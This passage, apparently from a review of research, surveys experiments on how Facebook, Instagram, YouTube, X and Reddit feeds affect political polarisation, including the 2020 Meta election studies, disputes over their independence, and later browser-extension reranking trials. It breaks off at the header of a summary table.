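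The date of the final survey can change the conclusion too. Four months into the Turkish experiment, people assigned to pro-government outlets felt more negative about the AKP than the control group did, which looked like a backfire effect. Affective polarisation had also fallen by then. Three months later, the same people felt warmer towards the AKP than the control group did, and the reduction in polarisation had disappeared.

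## Experiments run with Meta during the 2020 US election

When researchers add opposing content from outside a platform, they leave its ranking in place, and in Levy's study that ranking limited how much of the content participants saw. In the US 2020 Facebook and Instagram Election Study, academics worked with Meta, which owns both platforms, and could change the feeds directly. They ran experiments on consenting users in the months around the November 2020 presidential election. Neither changing the feed nor leaving the platform had a statistically significant overall effect on issue or affective polarisation, and researchers still disagree about what this means.

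### Who controlled the research

Talia Jomini Stroud of the University of Texas at Austin and Joshua Tucker of New York University led the academic side, with 15 other academics in the core team. The academics chose the research questions and designs. According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023), Meta could reject a design only for legal, privacy or feasibility reasons. The academic lead authors had the final say over the analysis and the text, and Meta could not block publication. The team registered its analysis plans before the data became available.

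Meta paid for the study but did not pay the academics for their work on it. *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2024), one of the project's papers, discloses that some of the academics had other financial ties to Meta, such as grants or consulting fees.

Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) describes the outside researchers as fully independent. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison who observed the project for more than 500 hours, judged the studies rigorous and trustworthy but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model for future research.

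Hendrix (2023) interviewed Wagner about these limits in *Examining the Meta 2020 US Election Research Partnership*. Meta did not let the academics invent new ways of ranking posts, so they could not test a feed built to reduce hostility. They could not access raw data on individual users either, but they could check the code and watch Meta's researchers run it. For one paper, the academics asked for data on who was connected to whom and understood that Meta had refused. After the journal had accepted the paper, a Meta researcher told them that some network data could have been available. Wagner could not tell whether Meta's staff had withheld something or the two sides had misunderstood each other.

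Meta's researchers also recommended finishing the feed experiments first, and they expected those papers to show the smallest effects. Wagner notes that this could have an innocent explanation, since experiments are quicker to analyse and easier to publish in leading journals. When the first papers appeared in July 2023, Meta's Nick Clegg presented them as further evidence that key features of its platforms do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Wagner and the journal *Science* objected that Clegg had gone beyond the findings.

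Another dispute concerns the project's use of Meta's software to classify users and posts. In *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, critics argue that relying on a platform's own classifiers makes findings hard to replicate. In *Scientific standards suffer from misrepresenting past work*, González-Bailón and Lazer (2025), two of the project's academics, agree that companies have too much power over data but deny letting Meta control how they coded their variables.

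### Fewer posts from like-minded sources

*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues, reports the experiment that bears most directly on opposing views. The researchers first measured what American adults saw on Facebook in the three months before the experiment. One of Meta's classifiers gave each user a score from 0 (left-leaning) to 1 (right-leaning), and each page or group received the average score of its audience. The researchers counted sources at 0.4 or below as liberal, those at 0.6 or above as conservative, and the rest as neither. These labels describe the source of a post, not its content, so a conservative friend's holiday photographs count as like-minded content for a conservative user.

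The median user got 50.4 per cent of their content from like-minded sources and 14.7 per cent from cross-cutting ones. Political content and news each made up less than 7 per cent of what the median user saw. About a fifth of users got more than three-quarters of their content from like-minded sources, which fits the idea of an echo chamber. Slightly more users, however, got less than a quarter of their content from like-minded sources.

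The experiment included 23,377 users and ran from 24 September to 23 December 2020. For a randomly chosen half, Facebook moved all posts from like-minded friends, pages and groups down the feed. The researchers used the strongest demotion that would not leave some people's feeds nearly empty. They reduced like-minded content instead of increasing it because they worried an increase might polarise participants.

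Like-minded sources supplied 36.2 per cent of what the treatment group saw, against 53.7 per cent in the control group. Cross-cutting sources supplied 27.9 per cent, against 20.7 per cent, and sources that were neither supplied 35.9 per cent, against 25.6 per cent. Sources that were neither therefore made up about 59 per cent of the 17.5-point difference in the like-minded share, and cross-cutting sources only 41 per cent.

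The increase in opposing content looks even smaller when counted in posts. The control group saw about 267 posts on a typical day and the treatment group 255. At those volumes, the treatment added roughly 16 posts a day from cross-cutting sources. Political content made up 13.5 per cent of the average participant's Facebook feed, according to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. If the same share of the added posts was political, participants saw only about two more political posts a day from these sources, compared with 24 retweets a day in Bail's Twitter experiment. The Facebook experiment therefore tests the effect of seeing less from one's own side fairly well, but it is a weak test of seeing more arguments from the other side.

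People's own behaviour also partly offset the reduction in like-minded posts. Nyhan and colleagues found that the treatment group was more likely to engage with the like-minded posts that remained and less likely to engage with any given cross-cutting post. Uncivil posts fell from 3.15 to 2.81 per cent of what the group saw, and the group spent about as much time on Facebook as before.

None of the eight main attitude measures changed significantly. They included affective polarisation, ideological extremity, opinions on issues and beliefs about election misconduct. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero. The other was 0.056 SD, which would mean that people's votes and views of candidates had become slightly more consistent with their ideology, but this estimate was less precise. The researchers concluded that they could rule out effects larger than 0.12 SD in either direction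 on any of the eight measures.

A limit of 0.12 SD is fairly loose. Affective polarisation in the US has grown by an average of 0.021 SD a year since 1978, according to an estimate that Allcott and colleagues cite, so 0.12 SD equals nearly six years of growth. For affective polarisation itself, however, the experiment was precise enough to detect an effect of about 0.02 SD, smaller than the 0.03 SD in Levy's study. The experiment also found no sign of the backfire effect that Bail and colleagues found among Republicans. Nyhan's team estimated 272 effects in subgroups, including liberals and conservatives, and none was significant after correction for the number of tests.

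The treatment changed several things at once, so opposing effects could have cancelled out. If fewer posts from allies made people less polarised while more posts from opponents irritated them, the average could have stayed the same. The experiment cannot separate these effects.

### A chronological feed and a feed without reshares

Andrew Guess, Neil Malhotra and Jennifer Pan led two other experiments, which also lasted three months. In one, they and their colleagues gave randomly chosen Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed, expecting it to reduce both issue and affective polarisation (Guess, Malhotra et al., 2023, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*).

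The chronological feed cut the time participants spent on Facebook by about a fifth. The control group spent 73 per cent more time there each day than the average monthly user, while the group with the chronological feed spent 37 per cent more. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that participants spent some of the time they saved on TikTok and YouTube.

The changes in content could be expected to push attitudes in different directions. On Facebook, uncivil posts fell by 43 per cent, from a base of 3.2 per cent of the feed. But political content rose by 15 per cent, and content from sources that Guess and colleagues classed as untrustworthy rose by 69 per cent, from a base of 2.6 per cent. On Instagram, political and untrustworthy content rose by less, and incivility did not fall.

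In the other experiment, described in *Reshares on social media amplify political news* (2023), Facebook removed every post reshared from another user, page or group. The researchers tested whether the viral content that spreads this way makes people more hostile. Of the 14.6 million users invited, 193,880 (1.3 per cent) agreed to take part.

Removing reshares from participants' feeds cut political news by more than half and content from untrustworthy sources by 31 per cent. Participants also knew less about recent news events. Most of the political news that people see on Facebook comes from reshares, including news from reliable outlets, so taking them out also removed useful information.

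Neither experiment found a significant effect on issue or affective polarisation. But neither increased people's exposure to the other side, as the shares of content in the three feed experiments show:

| Facebook feed | From like-minded sources | From cross-cutting sources |
|---|---|---|
| Normal ranking | 53.7% | 20.7% |
| Like-minded sources demoted | 36.2% | 27.9% |
| Chronological | 48.1% | 18.7% |
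| No reshares | 51.1% | 19.7% |

The chronological feed and the feed without reshares contained slightly less content from both sides and more from moderate sources. Their results therefore cannot show whether more opposing content would moderate or provoke people. The results do agree with Milli and colleagues' finding that Twitter's ranking gives people a somewhat larger share of posts from the other side than a chronological feed does.

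The two studies' findings about feelings seem to conflict, since ranked tweets made Twitter users feel worse about their opponents. However, Milli and colleagues recorded reactions to single posts, while Guess and colleagues measured general attitudes weeks or months into the experiment. In addition, uncivil posts were rare on Facebook by Meta's measure, but hostility was common in the Twitter users' ranked feeds.

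### Leaving the platforms altogether

Before the 2018 US midterm elections, Hunt Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and two colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for a month. These users stopped seeing posts from both allies and opponents, and Facebook's ranking no longer affected what they saw. Nearly 2,900 people entered the experiment. Deactivation reduced an overall index of polarisation, mainly because issue polarisation fell by 0.10 standard deviations. Affective polarisation fell by 0.06 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant.

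The 2020 version was much larger, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who each spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. Allcott and colleagues offered a randomly chosen 27 per cent of them (the treatment group) $150 to stay away for the six weeks before the election. The rest (the control group) received $25 to stay away for one week, so that both groups would have a similar experience of the study and be about equally likely to finish it. In the five weeks when only the treatment group was being paid to stay away, about 15 per cent of its members used the platform on a given day, compared with about 90 per cent of the control group.

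The researchers estimated effects on compliers, the people who left because they were paid to. Affective polarisation fell by 0.031 SD among Facebook users and 0.030 SD among Instagram users. Neither result was significant after correction for multiple tests, and the confidence interval for Facebook ran from almost zero to a fall of 0.062 SD. If the Facebook estimate is correct, five weeks away reversed about a year and a half of the long-term rise in affective polarisation. For issue polarisation, the researchers could rule out changes larger than 0.04 SD in either direction, so they did not replicate the fall of 0.10 SD from 2018.

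Allcott and colleagues suggest that people get so much political information during a presidential election that removing one source makes little difference. Another possible explanation is that they asked about different issues in the two studies. The first explanation is plausible, but the 2018 experiment also took place before a national election, so it holds only if people got much less political information during the midterms.

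People who left Facebook also took part less in politics, mainly because they posted less about it and signed fewer petitions online, and they became worse at recognising recent news events. There was weaker evidence that they believed less misinformation. They also became slightly less likely to vote for Donald Trump, equivalent to 1.3 per cent of Trump voters switching to Joe Biden, but this effect narrowly missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

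Leaving Facebook increased issue polarisation among strong Democrats and seemed to reduce it among strong Republicans. The researchers suggest that both groups may have moved towards Democratic positions, which would have taken Democrats further from the centre and Republicans closer to it.

The effect of leaving Facebook can also depend on whom people meet offline. Nejla Asimovic and colleagues had users in Bosnia and Herzegovina deactivate their accounts during a week of genocide remembrance in 2019. Those who left felt colder towards other ethnic groups than those who stayed. The difference probably came from people in ethnically uniform areas, who had few ways to meet members of those groups offline and may have had contact with them through Facebook. The sample was small, at about 550 people.

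### Emergency changes to the comparison feed

Meta changed the ranked feed during the experiment that compared it with a chronological feed. Around the election, it introduced 63 temporary "break-glass" measures, which it had prepared for an emergency, partly to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, argue that Guess and colleagues should have reported these changes, because readers could otherwise conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking protects people from misinformation better than a chronological feed does.

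Bagchi and colleagues used a separate dataset from Meta to count views of news articles in the year around the experiment. After election day, the share of views going to untrustworthy outlets fell by about 24 per cent, and it stayed low until March 2021. The researchers acknowledge that a surge of misinformation before the election could have exaggerated this drop, and that their definition of an untrustworthy source differs from the one in the original study.

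A rough calculation shows how much the emergency measures could matter. In the experiment, the share of untrustworthy content was 41 per cent lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. Suppose the measures cut that share in the ranked feed by 24 per cent throughout the experiment and left the chronological feed unchanged. Without them, the ranked feed's share would have been

0.59 / 0.76 = 0.78

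of the chronological feed's, or 22 per cent lower. The measures could therefore explain nearly half of the difference, but on these figures they would not reverse it. The true contribution is probably smaller, since the drop that Bagchi and colleagues found covers only a little over half of the experiment.

The consequences for polarisation are less clear. If the measures also made the ranked feed less divisive than usual, the experiment could have missed a benefit of switching to the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues measured news viewing, not attitudes, so their data cannot show whether this happened.

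The research team replied that the changes limit how far the results generalise but do not invalidate them. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between a chronological feed and the ranked feed Facebook used that autumn. The original paper had also warned that a different ranking system might produce different results. This is a reasonable defence of the estimate, but many people cited the study as evidence about Facebook's algorithm in general, and the changes matter a great deal for that use.

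*Science* published the criticism in September 2024 with *Context matters in social media*, an editorial by two of its editors (Thorp and Vinson, 2024). Slashdot's *Science Editors Raise New Doubts on Meta's Claims It Isn't Polarizing* reproduces part of a *Wall Street Journal* report in which Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief, said that no correction was warranted but that readers of the paper should know about the concerns. Meta said it had been open with the researchers about its actions. A correction to the paper, Guess (2024), followed in December.

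This objection applies less to the other experiments. When Facebook demoted like-minded sources or removed reshares, both the treatment and control groups still had ranked feeds, so the emergency measures probably affected both. The deactivation experiment ended on election day, so measures that Meta introduced afterwards cannot explain its results, although Iyer notes that some emergency measures were already taking effect about two weeks before the election.

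### What the null results can rule out

The experiments are strong evidence that a simple change to Facebook's feed would not have made Americans noticeably less polarised within three months. They are much weaker evidence about whether Facebook had helped to polarise Americans over the previous decade. SIEPR's *Facebook went away. Political divides didn't budge* reports that Gentzkow considers it possible that Facebook had done so.

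The table shows what share of any polarisation built up over years of Facebook use would disappear during the five-week deactivation experiment if that polarisation halved over a fixed period after people left. The last column divides 0.04 SD, the largest fall in issue polarisation consistent with the results, by that share.

| Time for the effect to halve | Share gone after five weeks | Largest accumulated effect consistent with the results |
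|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | 82% | 0.05 SD |
| Six months | 12% | 0.3 SD |
| Five years | 1.3% | 3 SD |

The experiment shows that Facebook's effects were small if those effects fade within weeks, but it provides almost no evidence of their size if they fade over years. Researchers have found that the effects of single articles and short treatments mostly fade quickly, but a political identity built up over ten years may last much longer.

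The timing could also have hidden an effect. Wagner told Hendrix that an election is probably when researchers are least likely to find a fall in polarisation, because campaigns, television and friends all remind people which side they are on. Wagner's ideal study would have started nearly two years before the vote and varied when people received the treatment. However, much of the public concern is about what feeds do to voters in the last weeks of a campaign, which is the period the experiments tested.

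Nyhan and colleagues tested only a reduction in like-minded content, for ethical reasons, and they note that an increase might have a larger effect. The participants were also volunteers, although weighting made the samples more like the wider population of users. About one in 500 of the 10.6 million people invited to the Facebook deactivation experiment ended up in the main sample, which was more liberal and more interested in politics than Facebook users in general.

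*Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that randomised trials work well when each person's outcome is independent of everyone else's, but poorly for collective outcomes such as the polarisation of a society. The 2020 experiments, like others on individual users, leave out effects that spread between friends or come from changes in what people post.

The platforms have also changed since 2020. Munger points out in *Is The Best Social Science Good Enough?* that the chronological feed experiment took place before Instagram, under pressure from TikTok, moved to a much more heavily algorithmic feed, and he considers the study "already historical". Nobody can repeat it on the platform as it was. Nearly all the participants had also used ranked feeds for years, so the researchers could measure only the effect of stopping. Starting to use a ranked feed need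 not have the opposite effect, as Scimex's *The algorithmic feed on X could be shifting political views toward conservatism* notes in its account of a later experiment on X.

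## Experiments that change rankings without the platform's help

In 2020, Meta did not let the academics test a feed built to reduce hostility. Other researchers have changed rankings without asking a platform, by building a copy of a site, rearranging feeds inside users' web browsers, or paying people to switch a setting the platform already offers.

### A copy of YouTube with slanted recommendations

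Liu and colleagues built a site that looked like YouTube and filled it with real YouTube videos on a single political issue, along with YouTube's recommendations for them. Between 2021 and 2024 they ran four studies, one on gun control and three on the minimum wage, with 8,883 American participants.

In the first three studies, participants gave their opinions about a week before watching any videos, and the researchers divided them into liberal, moderate and conservative thirds. Each participant then watched an opening video, picked the next from four recommendations, and continued for up to five videos. Liberals and conservatives began with a video from their own side, and moderates with one from a randomly chosen side. Some participants always saw two recommendations from each side (2/2), while others saw three from the same side as the video they had just watched and one from the other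 (3/1). Everyone answered the opinion questions again immediately afterwards.

Compared with balanced lists, the slanted lists raised the share of like-minded videos that people chose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) reports a controlled experiment in which personalised rankings that rewarded engagement led people to consume more extreme content.

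Participants' opinions hardly changed. Liu's team scored opinions from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) and compared the two kinds of list in four groups of participants in each study. Ten of the twelve comparisons showed no significant difference. Both exceptions came from the third study, where slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 points to the right and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 points to the right. Affective polarisation did not reliably change.

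The studies could reliably detect differences of 0.02 to 0.04 points. A difference of 0.04 would arise if 16 per cent of participants moved one step on every five-point question, so the studies were fairly sensitive to changes in opinion. However, the change in what people watched was small. The slant followed the last video, not the person, so one contrary choice turned it round. Someone choosing at random from 3/1 lists would pick the opening video's side with these probabilities:

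| Choice | Balanced (2/2) | Slanted (3/1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% |
| 2 | 50% | 63% |
| 3 | 50% | 56% |
| 4 | 50% | 53% |
| Average | 50% | 62% |

An extra 12 percentage points over four choices is about half a video. By the same calculation, the slanted lists replaced about a quarter of an opposing video among liberals and about half of one among conservatives.

The researchers also compared moderates who started with a conservative video with those who started with a liberal one, a difference of at least one whole video. Some of the estimated effects were two or three times the smallest ranking effect that the studies could reliably detect. If changing half a video has half the effect, the effect of the slanted lists could easily have been too small to detect.

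In the fourth study, researchers tested the idea of a rabbit hole by showing 1,032 people fixed sequences of videos about the minimum wage that either stayed equally extreme or became more extreme. Rising extremity had no detectable effect on opinions, although moderates did move towards whichever side they watched. In transcripts of the real videos, the recommendations that followed extreme videos were slightly more moderate, which suggests that YouTube was not leading viewers to increasingly extreme videos.

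Participants spent an average of 23 minutes on the site, which is long for an experiment of this kind but short compared with years of using YouTube. Unlike YouTube's, the recommendations ignored viewing history. Liu and colleagues do not rule out effects of long exposure, or effects on a small, susceptible minority. Their results are mainly evidence against the claim that a single session of slanted recommendations radicalises ordinary viewers.

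### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi and colleagues changed the tone of the feed. In the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that intercepted their "For You" feed. The extension sent the posts to a server, where a large language model scored the political ones, and then displayed the posts in a new order. The feed took about three seconds longer than usual to open, including for the control groups.

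The model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including dislike of the other party's supporters, support for political violence, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that expressed at least four counted as hostile. Before the intervention, they made up about a third of the political posts participants saw and 10.6 per cent of all posts.

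The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so that participants saw 91 per cent fewer of them than the control group. In the other, with 529 people, it took hostile posts that matched the participant's own politics from other participants' feeds and inserted them. This increased exposure to hostile posts by 23 per cent. Both experiments lasted ten days, but the extension did not change the feeds for the first three.

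One day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group (95 per cent confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). Those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder (0.17 to 4.79). The effects did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

Short surveys inside the feed showed that hostile posts also changed people's mood. Seeing fewer of them lowered anger by about 5 points out of 100 and sadness by about 4, and seeing more raised both by similar amounts. The survey after the experiment no longer detected these effects. About three-quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, so they are unlikely to have guessed what answers the researchers wanted. Time on the site, posting, likes and reposts did not change significantly.

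The inserted posts show that hostile like-minded content can make people colder towards their opponents. This is compatible with the null result of the 2020 Facebook experiment, in which researchers demoted everything from like-minded sources, hostile or not.

Oddly, a 23 per cent increase had as large an effect as a 91 per cent reduction. Attacks from one's own side may be especially powerful, or the first few hostile posts may matter most. The similarity could also be due to chance. If the effect were proportional to the number of hostile posts, the increase should have cooled feelings by about half a degree, which is within the confidence interval.

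### The comparison with three years of national change

Piccardi and colleagues write that the two effects equal 3 and 3.6 years of change in affective polarisation in the United States. They divided each effect by the long-term trend, which on these figures is about 0.7 degrees a year:

2.11 degrees / 0.7 degrees a year = 3 years

The comparison helps readers judge a number on an unfamiliar scale, but it is imprecise. The confidence interval for reduced exposure runs from about two months to nearly six years of change. The comparison also depends on which trend is used. Levy's estimates for 1996 to 2016 imply that the thermometer gap grew by 0.2 to 0.5 degrees a year, and at that pace 2.11 degrees would equal four to eleven years of change.

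The researchers measured the effect of a week of calmer posts the next day, whereas the national change has lasted, so the comparison doesn't mean that the posts undid three years of change. Other treatments against partisan animosity lost about three-quarters of their average effect within a week. If the same happened here, about half a degree would remain, which is less than the national change in one year.

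A platform could keep such a ranking running permanently, as Piccardi and colleagues point out, so a fading effect would matter less than it does for a single conversation or video. Ten weeks of the ranking would not necessarily reverse thirty years of the national trend, however. Demoting hostile posts can at most remove their influence, and the experiment does not show how much of the trend they caused.

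Outside experts disagreed mildly about the result's importance. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi called a two-degree shift meaningful and repeated the three-year comparison. Daniel Gayo Avello, another computer scientist, praised the method but said it was unclear how long the effects last and how they influence voting. Both noted that the experiment took place during a heated election. The researchers excluded about a quarter of the people they screened because less than 5 per cent of their feed was political, so the average X user would probably respond less.

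### Five alternative feeds on three platforms

In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) extended the browser method to Facebook, Reddit and X in a much larger study. They tested five ways of ranking posts with 9,386 American users between September 2024 and February 2025. They chose two of these methods themselves and the other three through a competition among researchers. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' own rankings, with the same loading delay as the other groups.

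Several of the rankers draw on bridging-based ranking, which promotes content valued by people on both sides of a divide. X's Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts, uses the same idea.

For example, a model might predict how much Blue and Red readers would value two posts about a wind farm, on a scale from 1 to 5. It predicts 5 from Blue readers and 2 from Red readers for a Blue activist's attack on the Red mayor, and 3 from each group for a report on local electricity bills. A system that adds up the scores ranks the attack first, by 7 to 6. A bridging system can use the lower of each post's two scores and rank the report first, by 3 to 2.

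The Diverse Approval ranker replaced posts about political and social issues with others that a language model scored at 3 or more for both the average Democrat and the average Republican. The scores were the model's predictions about readers, and the researchers did not systematically check them.

Two other rankers only reordered what the platform had supplied, including comments. Uprank Bridging used software from Google's Jigsaw unit to find signs of constructive writing, such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning, and moved those items up. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also did this and moved down insults, attacks on people's identity, moral outrage and similar content. On average, each ranker moved an item by about 30 per cent of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

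Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of the feed with posts that contradicted common ideas about the parties, such as a report that Texas produces more solar power than California. It alternated liberal-leaning and conservative-leaning posts. It also picked some posts because the user was likely to agree with the source but not the message, or the reverse.

Add News inserted stories from 95 reliable news outlets, up to 15 per cent of the feed, and matched them to topics the user had already seen. A quarter of the stories came from left-leaning outlets, half from moderate ones and a quarter from right-leaning ones.

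The table gives the effects in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results significant at the 5 per cent level. Negative numbers mean less affective polarisation in the first column of results and a worse experience of social media in the second.

| Ranker | Change to the feed | Affective polarisation | User experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Constructive items move up | −0.015 | −0.025 |
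| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Constructive items move up, hostile ones down | −0.042* | −0.016 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Surprising posts replace political ones | −0.020 | −0.064* |
| Diverse Approval | Posts meant to appeal to both parties replace political ones | −0.011 | −0.010 |
| Add News | News from a range of outlets | −0.044* | −0.068* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* |

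Stray and colleagues preregistered the combined estimate as their main result. They measured affective polarisation with an index of thermometer ratings and questions about how comfortable people would be with friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, a change significant only at the 10 per cent level. They compare this with a long-term rise of about 0.6 degrees a year, so the reduction equals about two and a half years of that rise. People seemed to feel slightly warmer towards the other party and slightly cooler towards their own, though neither change was significant by itself.

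The rankers had no significant overall effect on support for political violence, empathy with the other party, knowledge of the news or well-being.

The study lasted six months, but participants answered the final survey in January 2025, about four months after the reordering rankers started and three months after the others. These periods are still far longer than the week of changed feeds in Piccardi's experiment, and the results suggest that a small effect can persist while the new ranking stays in place.

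### Adding viewpoints or removing hostility

The five rankers allow a rough comparison between showing people other viewpoints and reducing the hostility they see. Challenging Stereotypes came closest to adding opposing views, since inserted posts leaning the other way would make up about a tenth of the feed. It had no significant effect on affective polarisation. Its confidence interval, roughly calculated from the published figures, runs from a reduction of 0.06 SD to an increase of 0.02 SD. A large backfire effect is therefore unlikely, at least for posts that the researchers had screened for outrage and extreme partisanship.

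Add News also brought in other viewpoints, but not many. If a quarter of the inserted stories came from outlets on the opposing side, those stories made up at most about 4 per cent of the feed. The effect of Add News could equally have come from the moderate outlets, or from news displacing angrier posts.

"Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" is the only ranker designed to demote hostile content, and its estimated effect is nearly three times that of "Uprank Bridging". This fits Piccardi's result. However, the difference between the two rankers is not statistically significant, and no other difference is large enough to rank the five with confidence. The two significant results would be borderline under a stricter threshold that accounts for the five tests.

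Overall, the rankers cut active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook (about 7 per cent of average use) and 0.20 minutes on Reddit (about 11 per cent), and raised it by 0.32 minutes on X (about 11 per cent). Diverse Approval, by contrast, cut time on X by half a minute and had no significant effect on Facebook or Reddit. Total time across the three platforms fell by about 2 per cent, which was significant only at the 10 per cent level.

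The increase on X is surprising if the company already ranks posts to keep people on the site as long as possible. But it fits the audits of X's feed, which found that ranking promotes posts that match users' values poorly. A company could then make its feed calmer without people spending less time on it, though the Facebook results show that this isn't true on every platform.

The new rankings also made people's experience slightly worse. The researchers asked whether participants had recently had a meaningful connection, learned something useful, or seen something that affected them badly or was bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, the two rankers that brought in the most unfamiliar political material, accounted for most of the decline, although Add News also reduced affective polarisation. Stray and colleagues suggest three reasons for the decline: news can be depressing,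 people dislike having their preconceptions contradicted, and both rankers displaced posts from accounts people had chosen to follow.

The sample was 62 per cent Democratic. About 17,000 people installed the extension, but only 3,739 completed the final survey. Dropout did not differ between the treatment and control groups, which makes bias less likely. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent about eight or nine minutes a day on the three platforms. It did not change what they saw on their phones.

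Stray and colleagues therefore expect a larger effect if a company adopted such a ranking for everyone. They also expect politicians and other prominent users to write more constructively if the ranking rewarded it, which applies Clementson's argument about supply to a better feed. But some would presumably learn to write posts that score well with the software without being more constructive.

### When removing toxic posts makes people feel worse

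The finding that calmer feeds can have drawbacks is stronger in another browser experiment, which shared some researchers and software with Stray's project. For *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (University of Warwick, 2026), Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit for six weeks. They followed 664 people, some during the 2024 election campaign and some outside it.

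Hiding toxic content increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations and raised the share of people with at least moderate symptoms by 12 percentage points. To check whether any gaps in the feed would have the same effect, the researchers hid a similar number of posts at random for some of the control group, which made no difference.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from others. Loneliness rose by 0.34 standard deviations, and the harm was greater for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary users and fewer from celebrities or organisations. People can learn what their acquaintances care about even from a rude argument.

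The Warwick results are hard to reconcile with those of Piccardi's team, who found that people felt less angry and sad when hostile posts moved down the feed. However, the Warwick study measured symptoms of depression, while Piccardi's team measured momentary emotions. The Warwick filter also removed rude posts on any subject, including comments by friends, while Piccardi's ranker moved only political posts that expressed several antidemocratic or hostile attitudes, and people could still find them by scrolling. In Stray's much larger experiment, demoting toxic content had no detectable effect on well-being. The Warwick result is a reason to measure mental health in future trials, and perhaps to prefer demotion to removal, but it needs to be replicated.

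The filter removed toxic political posts, and most of those that the researchers could assign to a side came from the user's own side. Filtering out hostility can therefore also change a feed's political balance by removing like-minded posts.

### Switching X's own algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested X's own ranking in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. X lets users choose between the algorithmic "For you" feed and a chronological one. In summer 2023, the researchers paid users to spend about seven weeks on a randomly assigned feed, and 4,965 completed the final survey. About 85 per cent said they had mostly or always used their assigned feed.

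Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants had used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one. The researchers randomly assigned people within each group to one of the two feeds, so they could measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed and of switching it off for the other 3,759.

Switching it on moved an index of opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD to the right (confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). People became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's President Zelensky positively.

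Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The estimated shift was 0.02 SD to the right, and the published figures imply that the experiment could rule out a leftward shift of more than about 0.03 SD. Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a significant effect on an index that combined affective polarisation with party identification.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the asymmetry by the accounts that people follow:

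1. The algorithmic feed adds posts from accounts the user does not follow, among them conservative activists.
2. The user likes some of these accounts and follows them.
3. If the user later returns to the chronological feed, posts from those accounts still appear in it.

People who had used the algorithmic feed for years had probably gone through the first two steps already. Switching the algorithm off reordered their posts and removed recommendations, but they still followed the same accounts. This would also help explain why Facebook users did not change their views when they received a chronological feed in 2020.

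The researchers collected evidence for each step. Posts they classed as conservative were about 20 per cent more common in the algorithmic feed than in the chronological one, while liberal posts were 3 per cent more common. Posts from news organisations fell from 27 to 11 per cent of the feed, and those from political activists rose from 22 to 27 per cent. People who switched the algorithm on followed more conservative activists, and those who switched it off did not unfollow them. In a chronological feed after the experiment, people who had switched the algorithm on would see 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than those who had stayed on the chronological feed.

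But the accounts people followed probably do not explain the whole effect. The share of people following any conservative account rose from 8.0 to 11.7 per cent, a difference of about ten people in a sample of 556. If only people who followed their first conservative account had changed their views, each would have had to move by more than 3 SD to shift the average by 0.12 SD. Some people may have added to the conservative accounts they already followed, and everyone who switched the algorithm on saw its posts directly. Nobody in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, which would be the clearest test of whether the effect persists.

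The asymmetry could also arise because the two groups contained different kinds of people. Users have to actively choose the chronological feed, and those who had done so were older and better educated on average. The result held when the researchers reweighted the groups to resemble each other, but they could not adjust for unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control.

The rightward shift may also have increased issue polarisation, since it seemed to come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The sample was too small to test this reliably.

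The algorithm also exposed Democrats to somewhat more opposing views, raising the conservative share of the political posts in their feeds from 5.4 to 9.3 per cent. Their own views did not move noticeably towards or away from those in the posts.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever content attracts engagement, and that in this setting such content happened to be conservative. If so, the same system could move people to the left in another country or year.

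### Comparing what each study varied

The four main studies changed different things, and none of them measured every outcome.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Opinions on issues | Affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
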